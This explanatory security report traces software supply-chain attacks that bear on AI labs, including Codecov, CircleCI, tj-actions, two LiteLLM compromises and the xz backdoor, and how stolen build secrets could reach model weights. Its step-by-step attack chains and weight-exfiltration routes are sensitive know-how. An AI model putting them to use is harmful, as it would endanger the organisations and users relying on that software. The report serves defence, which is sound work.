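Building its own PyTorch would have protected a lab if Khan and Stawinski had replaced a compiled release, but not if they had changed the main source code. The lab would then have compiled the harmful code itself and perhaps signed the result with its own key. The source archive on a release page may not be safe either, because the researchers thought an attacker might be able to replace some of the files there. A lab should instead fetch an exact version from the project's change history and check its cryptographic hash.

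Building from source still helps defenders, because engineers can read a change to source code and compare it with the previous version, which is much harder with a compiled file. This only helps if somebody reads the code. PyTorch is too large for most teams to review in full, so it is more realistic for them to review what changed since the last version they approved. Even then, a PyTorch build for NVIDIA GPUs uses closed-source libraries such as cuBLAS, which the lab can't compile.

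A private fork of PyTorch gives a lab more time to examine changes, and code that an attacker wrote for the public version may not work on it. But the more the fork differs from the public version, the harder it is to copy security fixes into it, and outsiders can't report mistakes in code they never see. The lab's own build system also becomes a target, since an intruder there could alter every copy the lab uses.

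Compiling Ray from source would not have stopped the ShadowRay attacks at all, because the attackers used features that every genuine copy contained.

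## What have breaches of shared build and developer services shown?

Intruders have repeatedly stolen passwords and keys from many organisations at once by breaching a build or developer service that those organisations shared. The five best-documented cases, from 2021 to 2026, put thousands of organisations at risk, though only a small fraction are known to have suffered harm. The companies and agencies that investigated these cases reported no theft of model weights. The intruders mostly took credentials and source code, which are what a build machine normally holds.

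### Why attackers want build services

A build service holds its customers' source code, their cloud keys and their publishing tokens, which work like passwords for uploading software to a public registry. An intruder finds all of these in one place and can often use the keys and tokens from anywhere.

The service also runs a lot of code that its customers did not write. When an engineer changes a program, the build machine typically downloads libraries and testing tools and runs them with nobody watching. These tools can often read the customer's secrets, because many build services pass secrets to programs as environment variables, which are settings that any program in the same session can read. A harmful testing tool can therefore steal a publishing token without exploiting a flaw.

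Khan and Stawinski did no harm when they broke into PyTorch's build system in 2023. The attackers in these five cases had other intentions.

### Codecov: one changed line

Codecov measures how much of its customers' code their tests cover. In 2021, customers' build machines sent it the results using a script called the Bash Uploader. Many of these machines downloaded a fresh copy of the script from Codecov's website and ran it immediately.

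The attacker got in with a key that Codecov had published by accident, according to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021). Codecov offered a public container image for customers who wanted to run its software themselves. Engineers build such images in layers, and an intermediate layer still contained a key to Codecov's Google cloud storage. The attacker used the key to edit the copy of the script that customers downloaded.

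The edit added one line that sent the build's environment variables and the address of the customer's code repository to the attacker's server. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) counts 108 periods when the altered script was online between 31 January and 1 April 2021.

A customer discovered the change by comparing the script's hash with the one on GitHub. Codecov had always offered this check but admitted that it had not documented the check properly. Customers who ran the check could avoid the altered script, and those who fetched the script from their own Codecov installation were very unlikely to have received the altered version. Codecov announced the breach on 15 April, two weeks after the customer's report.

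More than 29,000 customers used Codecov, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though not all of them ran the altered script. The security company Rapid7 disclosed that the attacker had accessed some of its source code, Security Magazine reported. By 29 April Codecov had evidence that the attacker had obtained particular customers' secrets, and it told those customers which secrets. It did not publish a total and could not identify the attacker.

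### CircleCI: a stolen login session

On 16 December 2022, malware infected a laptop belonging to an engineer at CircleCI, which runs builds for other companies, and CircleCI's antivirus software missed it. The company had more than a million users at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *DevOps platform CircleCI warns users about security breach* (2023).

CircleCI required a second proof of identity at login, but the malware got around this by stealing a session cookie, the data that keeps a browser logged in after that check (CircleCI, 2023). The intruder could then impersonate the engineer from another computer. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's live systems, so the intruder could get into those too.

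On 22 December the intruder copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted this data in storage, but the intruder took the encryption keys from a running program that needed them.

A customer was again the first to notice the breach. On 29 December 2022 it reported suspicious activity involving its GitHub account to CircleCI, which began replacing its customers' GitHub tokens two days later. On 4 January 2023, 13 days after the theft, the company told all customers to replace every secret they had stored with it.

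The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records that the repair took 673 hours, about four weeks. The ministry's teams used CircleCI to install software on its cloud platform, so an intruder might have been able to use a stolen key to install software there until someone cancelled the key.

When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it that someone had used the stolen secrets to enter their other systems. The true number may be higher. CircleCI wrote that it could not know whether the thief had used a particular key, because any misuse would happen on somebody else's systems. An intelligence service that quietly used one key to copy source code might never have appeared in the count.

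### tj-actions: four projects in a row

GitHub has its own build service, GitHub Actions. Customers assemble their builds from reusable steps called actions, many of them written by volunteers. One of these actions, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files an engineer has changed. More than 23,000 code repositories used it.

A build usually refers to an action by a tag, a label such as "v1" that the action's maintainers can move to different code. If they move it, the next build runs the new code even though the build's owner has changed nothing.

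*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructs how an attacker reached tj-actions through two other projects.

1. In late November 2024 a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that looks for errors in Java programs, stored a personal access token in a build. Eight days later the attacker proposed a change to the project. An unsafe setting let the build run the outsider's code with access to the token.
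2. On 11 March 2025 the attacker used this token to give a disposable account access to the main SpotBugs repository. The account added a malicious build job on a branch that existed for one second. The job stole the token of another maintainer, who also worked on a project called reviewdog.
3. Later that day the attacker moved a reviewdog tag to harmful code, then moved it back less than two hours later. tj-actions used reviewdog indirectly in its own builds, so the harmful code ran there and stole a token that could change tj-actions.
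4. On 14 March the attacker used a version of tj-actions written specifically to attack one project of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Coinbase's build ran it and leaked a token with permission to change that project.
5. Less than two hours later, the attacker moved every tj-actions tag to code that printed a build's secrets in its log.

Coinbase was therefore the apparent first target. Its agentkit project lets AI agents carry out cryptocurrency transactions. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and a maintainer removed the vulnerable build job 20 minutes before the mass attack. Coinbase told Unit 42 that the attack had caused no damage.

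The security company StepSecurity detected the mass attack on the day it happened, but this was more than three months after the theft at SpotBugs. The attacker had left few traces, partly because GitHub's audit log does not record tag changes for projects on its free plan. Unit 42 hypothesises that the attacker may have waited for a valuable organisation to depend on tj-actions, which Coinbase had started using only on 7 March. Unit 42 could not explain why such a careful attacker finally printed secrets where others could see them. If the attacker had not done so, the earlier thefts might have gone undetected for much longer.

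CISA's advisory *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) lists cloud access keys, GitHub tokens, publishing tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk from the flaw, CVE-2025-30066. CISA told affected organisations to replace these secrets immediately. According to a Hacker News post archived by GCVE, 218 repositories leaked secrets, about 1 percent of those using the action. This figure does not show how many of the leaks led to break-ins.

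The number of projects at risk grew quickly with each step away from reviewdog. Unit 42 found 3,047 public repositories that used the reviewdog action directly, and 159,986 three levels further down the chain of actions.

### LiteLLM in March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

Attackers published harmful versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. The March attack began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws.

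A criminal group called TeamPCP stole a Trivy access token through the same kind of unsafe GitHub setting that exposed SpotBugs (Akamai, 2026). Three weeks later, on 19 March, the group published a malicious Trivy release and pointed 75 of the 76 tags on Trivy's GitHub action to harmful code, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026).

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its builds as a safety check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows that LiteLLM's build script always installed the newest version of Trivy and did not verify the download. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, gave two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every build step shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent publishing credentials. Trivy only needed to read code, but this setup also let it read the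 token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, Python's public package registry.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system, and followed it 13 minutes later with version 1.82.8. Both versions searched for cloud keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and similar secrets, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). An NHS Digital cyber alert (2026) warned that the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

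The malware was discovered partly by luck. A mistake in version 1.82.8 made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed a machine at the company FutureSearch. The company's researchers identified the cause 69 minutes after the first upload, according to Integrity360 (2026). The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used a stolen maintainer account to close it. Better-written malware might have taken longer to find. Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed it, but this is probably too strong, since security companies regularly scan new packages on PyPI.

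Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while the times in the NHS alert imply almost three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is probably the most reliable figure because PyPI's staff blocked the package.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time and used them to estimate how many customers install new versions automatically:

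119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

Customers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 percent of installations took the latest version by default. Customers running LiteLLM's official container image were not affected by the breach because the image used fixed versions of its components.

The number of victims is much less certain. In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and 430,000 build pipelines, and it named NVIDIA and AWS among those potentially affected. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that the figures are a reconstruction of who might have been exposed, and that CloudSEK said they needed independent verification. They do not show that anyone broke into NVIDIA or AWS. There is better evidence for Mercor, which recruits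 experts to help train AI models. CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026) links to a TechCrunch report of 31 March in which Mercor said it had been hit by an attack connected with LiteLLM.

### LiteLLM in October 2026: a key that nobody cancelled

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its builds and began replacing permanent publishing credentials with temporary ones. According to LiteLLM (2026), it was also adding provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source code and build system produced a file. In October an attacker got around these measures by taking over the build system.

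*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack from the key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May. The key gave access to an internal platform for running AI agents, which held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token gave control of all the company's repositories because it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and nobody had limited its permissions.

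The attacker entered the platform on 10 October and soon also stole two engineers' tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). On 21 October, the attacker changed the release system to take its code from a lookalike repository whose owner's name differed from the real owner's by a hyphen.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had let any engineer approve a release started by another, so that it could publish more often. The attacker used one of two stolen tokens to start the release and the other to approve it.

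LiteLLM's pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. In November the company stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no longer a stored key to steal. This change would not have prevented the October attack, because the attacker got LiteLLM's own pipeline to sign the malicious version.

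Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack about 26 minutes after the version reached PyPI. PyPI blocked the version after about 1 hour and 45 minutes, but the harmful container images remained available for almost another hour. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), several of LiteLLM's container tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to infected images. This exposed some customers who had been safe in March because they used the official image.

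The malware was also more thorough. According to Cornelißen, it targeted passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, build secrets and the keys that LiteLLM stores for its users' accounts with AI companies. It also installed a backdoor.

Martin reported that by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in linked to the release, despite the roughly 49,000 downloads. Wiz thought the attacker's tests of stolen Amazon logins matched "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account at the owner's expense. A state would probably have used the logins differently.

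### The five cases compared

| Incident | Way in | First intrusion to discovery | Possibly exposed | Known harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codecov, 2021 | Storage key in a public container image | 2 months | Some of 29,000 customers | Source code accessed at Rapid7; total unpublished | A customer checking a hash |
| CircleCI, 2022–23 | Malware on an engineer's laptop | 13 days | Some of over 1 million users | Fewer than 5 customers reported intrusions | A customer |
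| tj-actions, 2025 | Token exposed to an outsider's code at SpotBugs | Over 3 months | Over 23,000 repositories | 218 repositories leaked secrets | Outside researchers |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Poisoned Trivy scanner | Up to 5 days | 119,000 downloads; 2,500 organisations by CloudSEK's estimate | Mercor said it was hit | Outside researchers, after a crash |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Published key that nobody cancelled | 11 days | About 49,000 downloads | No confirmed break-in by 26 October | An outside researcher |

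The exposure figures count different things and can't be ranked. A single user account, for example, may hold the secrets of a large company.

In all five cases, someone outside the supplier gave the first warning. A lab therefore can't count on a supplier to notice an intruder in time to warn it. Defenders seem to find malicious packages faster than they did in 2021, but this helps little when a thief can test stolen keys within hours. The cases are also a biased sample because they include only attacks that were discovered. Several of these attackers acted conspicuously, and none has been publicly identified as a state. A state that took secrets from one build and left the others alone would be much harder to detect.

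### What recurs, and what would have stopped it

Long-lived secrets contributed to every case. The attacker held the SpotBugs token for three months before using it, and LiteLLM's master key still worked more than four months after the company marked it for cancellation. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that gives a build a short-lived token for each release. A stolen token is then nearly useless the next day, but the system doesn't stop an attacker who controls the build.

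Movable version labels spread the harmful code in the tj-actions and Trivy attacks, and in LiteLLM's container images in October. Much of the remaining spread happened because builds automatically fetched Codecov's script and the newest versions of Trivy and LiteLLM, without anyone deciding to accept a change. CircleCI is the exception, because its customers were exposed without installing anything, having already given the supplier their keys.

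| Incident | What the supplier could have done | What the customer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Codecov | Kept the key out of its public image | Checked the script's hash before running it |
| CircleCI | Required a further check before access to live systems | Used short-lived credentials instead of storing permanent ones |
| tj-actions | Kept powerful tokens out of builds that run outsiders' code | Named an exact version of the code instead of a tag |
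| LiteLLM, March | Fixed the version of Trivy and kept publishing tokens away from it | Fixed the version of LiteLLM, or waited a day |
| LiteLLM, October | Cancelled the key, or kept the office-device approval rule | Fixed the version of LiteLLM, or waited a day |

Pinning software to an exact version would have protected most customers in four of the five cases. It wouldn't have helped CircleCI's customers, and anyone who had pinned the harmful version would have kept using it.

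These judgements were also made with hindsight. LiteLLM dealt with the causes of the March attack, hired outside investigators and was still breached seven months later through a different mistake. Its customers could choose whether to install a new version within hours of its release, but they had no way to know that an old key still worked.

### What would stolen build secrets give an intruder at a lab?

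Suppose a lab keeps its model weights on a separate network that does not accept connections from the internet but uses ordinary build services for the rest of its work. An intruder with the build secrets could probably copy much of the source code those services handle. If this included training code, the intruder might learn the lab's research methods.

The intruder might also enter the cloud accounts that engineers use for development, or publish a harmful version of a software library under the lab's name. Stolen keys for an AI service would let a thief run the lab's models at someone else's expense, but not download the weights.

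The secrets alone would not give an attacker access to the separate network, because a key is useful only to someone who can reach the system that accepts it. Malware like that in the LiteLLM release could collect keys if a lab brought it into the isolated cluster, but it would have no direct way to send them out. LiteLLM's October warning likewise addressed people who had installed the release on internet-connected computers.

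This protection fails if the lab also keeps checkpoints in cloud storage that accepts a valid key from anywhere. An intruder who stole a build key with permission to read that storage could copy the weights without reaching the cluster. The lab would have to keep keys with that permission out of its builds and restrict the storage to its own network.

The software that the lab brings into the cluster is harder to separate from the lab's builds. If the build service that holds the stolen secrets also produces the cluster's containers, an intruder could add code that later runs beside the weights. That could be enough to sabotage a training run, though not to get the weights out. A lab can reduce this risk by building the cluster's software on a separate system that shares no credentials with everyday development. An attack like the TanStack one at OpenAI would then give the intruder no direct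 way to change what the cluster runs, although harmful changes to the source code could still pass review.

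## What does the xz backdoor show about patient attacks on common Linux components?

A person or group using the name Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years on XZ Utils, a small compression tool found on nearly every Linux system, became a maintainer, and then added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's machines. Jia Tan earned this access, unlike the intruders who breached build services, who stole theirs. An engineer discovered the backdoor, catalogued as CVE-2024-3094, in March 2024, before it reached any major stable release of Linux. An intruder already on a lab's network might have used it to take over one machine after another, though it would not by itself have let an outsider into an isolated training cluster.

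### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils without pay since 2009. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how Collin came to share control of it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch to the project's mailing list |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin accepts Jia Tan's code for the first time |
| April–June 2022 | Accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project |
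| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan is adding changes to the project directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan builds and publishes version 5.4.2 |
| 22 June 2023 | An account named Hans Jansen proposes a speed improvement that the backdoor later relies on |
| 19 January 2024 | Jia Tan moves the project's website to a service under their own control |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the hidden code and publishes version 5.6.0 |
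| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1 with an updated backdoor |
| 28–29 March 2024 | Andres Freund alerts Linux distributions privately, then the public |

Kumar accused Collin of losing interest. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens answered that he should consider passing it on. Three weeks after the accusation, Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. The email addresses behind the complaints don't seem to appear anywhere else, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes.

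Jia Tan's work was mostly genuine. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 commits (recorded code changes), along with mailing-list messages and GitHub activity, and found that only eight commits were malicious. Most of Jia Tan's changes were to documentation and translations, which built a record of steady work without attracting close review. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and set up automated tests.

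The Jia Tan account also submitted patches to projects other than XZ Utils. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 of its patches across several projects. One patch in 2021 replaced a function in the libarchive library with a less secure one. Nobody noticed at the time, according to *XZ Utils Backdoor*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog.

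### How a compression library reached the login service

The backdoor targeted SSH, which administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. SSH does not need XZ Utils, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to notify systemd, the program that starts a machine's services, when SSH was ready. The modified SSH loaded a systemd library, which loaded liblzma, the compression library in XZ Utils. Harmful code in liblzma could therefore run inside SSH.

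Jia Tan split the backdoor between XZ Utils' public code repository, where anyone can read each change, and its release archives, which distributions usually compile. The repository held the harmful code, disguised in files for testing the compression software. Such files are often deliberately damaged data with no readable source, so reviewers had little reason to examine them closely.

The instruction to unpack that code and add it to the library appeared only in the release archives, in an altered copy of a common build script. Archives often contain generated files that are missing from the repository, so an extra script was not suspicious in itself. Reading all the readable source in the repository would not have revealed this instruction. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both archives, so checking the signatures would not have exposed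 the change either.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that the script acted only when the computer was building a Debian or RPM package (the two main package formats) for Linux on Intel-compatible processors. He suspected that the package condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

Once active, the backdoor replaced a function that SSH uses to check digital signatures during login. An attacker could then hide a command in their login data. Patrakov (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, relayed a preliminary analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, which found that the backdoor ran such a command only if it was signed with one fixed key.

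Every copy of the backdoor contained the public half of that key, which can check a signature but can't create one. Only someone with the private half could use the backdoor, so a rival who discovered it could not simply take it over. The signature also covered the target server's own key, so a message captured on one server presumably would not have worked on another. The holder of the private key didn't need a password or an account, because the command ran before login was complete.

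### The slow logins that exposed it

Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was using a test version of Debian when he noticed that SSH logins were taking too much processor time. A failed login that had taken 0.299 seconds took 0.807 seconds with the new liblzma. The delay came largely from the backdoor searching memory for the functions it needed. Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory mistakes in programs, and traced both problems to liblzma.

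The Valgrind errors had nearly exposed the backdoor earlier. They began appearing in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan published a misleading fix on 8 March, then made the real correction the next day by changing the disguised test files. As a trusted maintainer, Jia Tan could explain the problem away to the people investigating it.

The route into SSH was also about to close. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that this had hurried the attacker. Jia Tan had already begun asking a Fedora developer to adopt the new xz, and in late March the Jansen account and Jia Tan made similar requests to Debian and Ubuntu.

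A programming fault led to the discovery of the xz backdoor, as it did with the malware in LiteLLM's March 2026 release. A backdoor that started faster and caused no memory errors might have gone undetected for much longer.

### Which distributions shipped it?

The affected releases reached mainly test versions and distributions that update continuously.

| Distribution | Did it ship an affected release? | Did the backdoor work in SSH? |
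|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable and testing | Yes, from 26 February and 5 March | Yes |
| Fedora Rawhide | Yes | Probably, with version 5.6.1 |
| Fedora 40 beta | Yes, version 5.6.0 | Apparently not |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | Yes, from 7 to 28 March | Apparently |
| Arch Linux | Yes | No, because its SSH did not load liblzma |
| Stable Debian, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, SUSE Linux Enterprise | No | No |

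Bonaccorso (2024) reported in *xz-utils security update* that Debian knew of no affected stable version. Red Hat (2024) said that no version of its enterprise system was affected. Meissner (2024) explained in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library* that SUSE builds its enterprise system separately from Tumbleweed and had established that the malicious file was not in the enterprise system.

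Fedora 40 was partly lucky. To get around the Valgrind errors, its developers had turned off the feature that Jansen added to xz, and the backdoor's script skipped any build without that feature. Jones (2024), a Red Hat engineer, explained on a Fedora mailing list that version 5.6.1 fixed the errors but arrived during a freeze before the beta.

No released version of Ubuntu was affected, but the development version was. Canonical delayed the beta of Ubuntu 24.04 by a week and rebuilt all its compiled packages, because it couldn't yet rule out that the backdoor had altered other packages. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found at least 35 container images on Docker Hub, a public library of images, that still contained the backdoor. Some were old Debian development images, which Debian kept for historical purposes.

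There is no known case of anyone using the backdoor, so its owner's plans for it are unknown.

### Was a state behind it?

The operation's patience is the main reason to suspect a state. Whoever ran it spent about 2.4 years without visible income, apparently kept several false identities, and built a backdoor that only they could use. An intelligence service that wants lasting access to other countries' computers, without opening them to rivals, would have good reason to work this way. The security researcher Dave Aitel suggested that the operation fitted APT29, a hacking group widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service.

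But a criminal group or a company that sells hacking tools could also have wanted exclusive access, and could have sold or used it for a lot of money. The cost does not rule them out. A full-time engineer at $200,000 a year would have cost about $480,000 over that time, well below the $1 million listed in RAND's scale for one operation by a crime syndicate. The actual cost may have been lower, since much of Jia Tan's work looks part-time.

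Some observers looked for clues in the time zones recorded with Jia Tan's commits. Collin reviewed those commits on the project's site, Tukaani, and gave ordinary explanations for the odd ones. For example, one maintainer had sometimes recorded a change in the other's name by agreement.

The xz project now blames Jia Tan and "the team behind him" in its list of authors, which FreeBSD reproduces. The complaining accounts make a team plausible, though one person could have run them all. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts. It is unclear whether Jansen was part of the attack. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) notes that nobody has identified the operator and argues that nobody may ever do so.

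It is reasonable to suspect that a state was behind the backdoor, but nobody has published technical evidence connecting it to a government. For a lab, the attacker's identity matters less than the method, which any state could copy.

### What could it have done to an AI cluster?

If nobody had noticed the slow logins, the backdoor could have shipped in Ubuntu 24.04 and Fedora 40, both due in April 2024. Przymus and Durieux think Jia Tan was aiming at Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, due at the end of that month. This seems less likely, because minor updates to that system usually keep older versions of libraries. Ubuntu 24.04 would probably have mattered more to AI developers, because many GPU servers run Ubuntu and NVIDIA bases the operating system of its DGX servers on it.

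Almost every Linux server in a cluster runs SSH. Containers usually don't run their own SSH service, so an infected liblzma in a training container would probably have done nothing. The danger would have been on the host machines, where the attacker's command would normally have run with administrator rights. How much the attacker could do would have depended on which machines they could connect to.

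| Machine | Who can usually reach its SSH service | What the backdoor could have given |
|---|---|---|
| Login server open to the internet | Anyone | Control of the server from anywhere |
| Login server on the lab's internal network | Staff, or an intruder on that network | Control of the server after a first break-in elsewhere |
| GPU machines, storage and orchestrator | Login servers, and often one another | Control of one machine after another, including weights in memory |
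| Machines on an isolated network | Other machines on that network | Nothing, unless the attacker had another way in |

A lab's usual protections for SSH, such as employees' keys and two-factor authentication, would not have stopped the attacker, because the attacker's command ran before SSH finished checking them. Limiting which machines could connect would have worked much better, because the backdoor waited for an incoming connection and is not known to have contacted its owner. It would have gone unused on a cluster that accepted no outside connections.

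Isolation inside the cluster matters too. An attacker who entered the lab's internal network, for example through a malicious package on an engineer's laptop, could have used the xz backdoor to get into the cluster without a password. A lab could have reduced this risk by blocking SSH between GPU machines and allowing it only from a few closely monitored servers, though it would still have had to limit outgoing traffic.

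The backdoor worked only on Intel-compatible processors, so NVIDIA's newer servers that use its Arm-based Grace processors would have been safe from this version. A lab running its own version of Linux would also have been safe if its SSH service did not load liblzma.

The cleanup could have been expensive even if nobody had used the backdoor. Meissner warned that users probably could not detect a break-in by inspecting the machine itself. He advised users whose SSH service was open to the internet to reinstall their systems and replace any passwords and keys an intruder could have taken. Red Hat reinstalled or rebuilt all its systems that had run the affected Fedora versions. A lab doing this on thousands of GPU machines would have had to interrupt training.

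Jia Tan also came close to becoming a maintainer of the Linux kernel's own xz code. On 20 March 2024 Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as its maintainers. Cox found no sign that Collin meant harm. Kernel developers would still have reviewed Jia Tan's changes, but a trusted position there could have been more valuable to an attacker than the backdoor, because the kernel is privileged code that every lab runs.

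### Are such takeovers common?

Few such attacks have been confirmed, but xz was not the first. In 2018 a newcomer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, from a maintainer who had lost interest, and added code to steal cryptocurrency. Two weeks after Freund's message, two open-source foundations, OpenSSF and OpenJS, warned that the xz attack might not be isolated. Strangers had similarly tried to become maintainers of JavaScript projects that OpenJS hosts.

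Attackers can also adopt a project that nobody maintains, which takes much less patience. *Идеальный open-source* (Antipov, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Arch Linux's developers were urgently switching off a popular feature after someone took over abandoned packages in AUR, a collection maintained by Arch users, and added harmful code.

Stealing a developer's account can be quicker still. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how an attacker used one developer's GitHub account to replace release files for a tool from the French cloud company OVHcloud with files that stole secrets.

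An intruder might also attack the service that hosts the code. OpenNET's *Детали возможной атаки на GNU Savannah, позволявшей скомпрометировать репозитории Bash и Coreutils* (2026) describes how the security company Hacktron tested the defences of GNU Savannah, which hosts Bash and other basic Linux tools. The researchers gained full control of a server, replaced the login keys of Bash's maintainer, and found that they could have changed Bash's main repository. Savannah's administrators fixed the problems in May 2026.

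Given these shortcuts, most attackers have little reason to spend years earning trust. A state might still do so, because an attacker who has become a maintainer can make changes openly and answer questions about them, while other developers may notice an unexpected change from a stolen account. The number of known cases is a poor guide to the true number, since a successful operation would look like ordinary volunteer work.

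### Would better support or review catch the next one?

Paying maintainers would help with the weakness Jia Tan exploited most directly, Collin's lack of time and help. After the attack, XZ Utils gained a second long-term maintainer, and 322 people took part in the project's activity, compared with 19 active developers in the last stage before the backdoor's discovery. Most projects will never get such attention. Mastronardi points out that companies fund large projects such as the Linux kernel well but leave out many small ones that other software depends on.

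Money alone would not have been enough. Collin reviewed much of Jia Tan's work, and his account describes corrections, arguments and changes he rejected. He still missed a stray full stop that disabled the check for Landlock, a Linux security feature that limits what a program can access. Funding a second, independent reviewer would probably do more than paying an overworked maintainer to continue alone.

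Identity checks are another possible defence. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants in a July 2025 government summit on software supply chains stressed the importance of knowing who had developed and provided their software. Such checks might deter criminals, but an intelligence service can create a convincing identity or recruit a real developer. Automated searches for suspicious contribution patterns have a similar problem. Przymus and Durieux found that much of Jia Tan's behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a skilled and enthusiastic volunteer.

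With reproducible builds, independent parties compile the same source and compare the results. This would not have caught the backdoor if everyone had started from Jia Tan's archive, because they would all have produced the same infected library. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the altered script. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund disclosed the backdoor.

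An AI reviewer might well have spotted the full stop that Collin missed. The rest of the backdoor would have been harder to find by reading proposed changes, because the payload looked like damaged test data and the trigger was not in the repository. The reviewer would also have had to examine the release archive or the compiled library.

AI also reduces the effort this kind of attack takes. Jia Tan seems to have used translation software and other automated tools to produce some of the small contributions that built up trust. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could now make believable contributions easier to generate. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person who submits them, so that people can't use automated work to earn a maintainer's trust.

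## Could one compromised supplier reach every lab at once?

In May 2026 a single attack on a supplier put harmful code inside two AI developers, OpenAI and Mistral. Both companies say it reached employees' computers but not their main systems. Reaching every lab's training cluster at once would be much harder, because several conditions would have to be met at each lab.

### Four conditions

A malicious release does serious harm at a lab only if four conditions hold.

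1. The supplier publishes the harmful version without noticing.
2. The lab installs it before anyone raises the alarm.
3. It runs where the lab keeps model weights or the keys to them.
4. It can send something valuable out, or do damage on the spot.

The first condition has to hold only once, but the other three have to hold separately at each lab. Which of those three is most likely to fail depends on the supplier.

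| Supplier | Condition most likely to fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | 1: publishing it unnoticed | The attacker must get into NVIDIA's systems for building and signing drivers, and no public case exists |
| Framework | 2: installing it before the alarm | Labs decide when to change versions, which gives outsiders time to find the code |
| Cloud | 3: running where the weights are | The labs do not all keep their weights in the same cloud |
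| Developer tool | 3: running where the weights are | Most copies run on laptops and build machines |

Nobody has measured how often each condition fails, so these judgements are based on how the components work and on past incidents. An intruder in a cloud's control plane can skip the second condition, because customers do not have to install anything. For a thief using a driver or framework, the fourth condition is also a serious obstacle if the lab limits outgoing traffic.

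### A worked example

Suppose a harmful release goes out undetected with probability 0.2, and then reaches each of five labs independently with probability 0.5. A release reaches a lab if the last three conditions all hold. If each of those had a probability of 0.8, for instance, the probability of all three holding would be about 0.5. These numbers are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

P(at least one lab) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.194

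P(all five labs) = 0.2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.006

The attacker has almost a one in five chance of reaching at least one lab, but less than a one in a hundred chance of reaching all five. Raising the second probability from 0.5 to 0.95 barely changes the chance of reaching at least one lab, but it increases the chance of reaching all five about 25-fold, to 0.155.

One well-protected lab is enough to keep the chance of reaching all five low. With four labs at 0.95 and one at 0.1, it falls to 0.016. The other four labs are no safer as a result, so the chance of reaching every lab is a poor measure of the damage an attacker could do.

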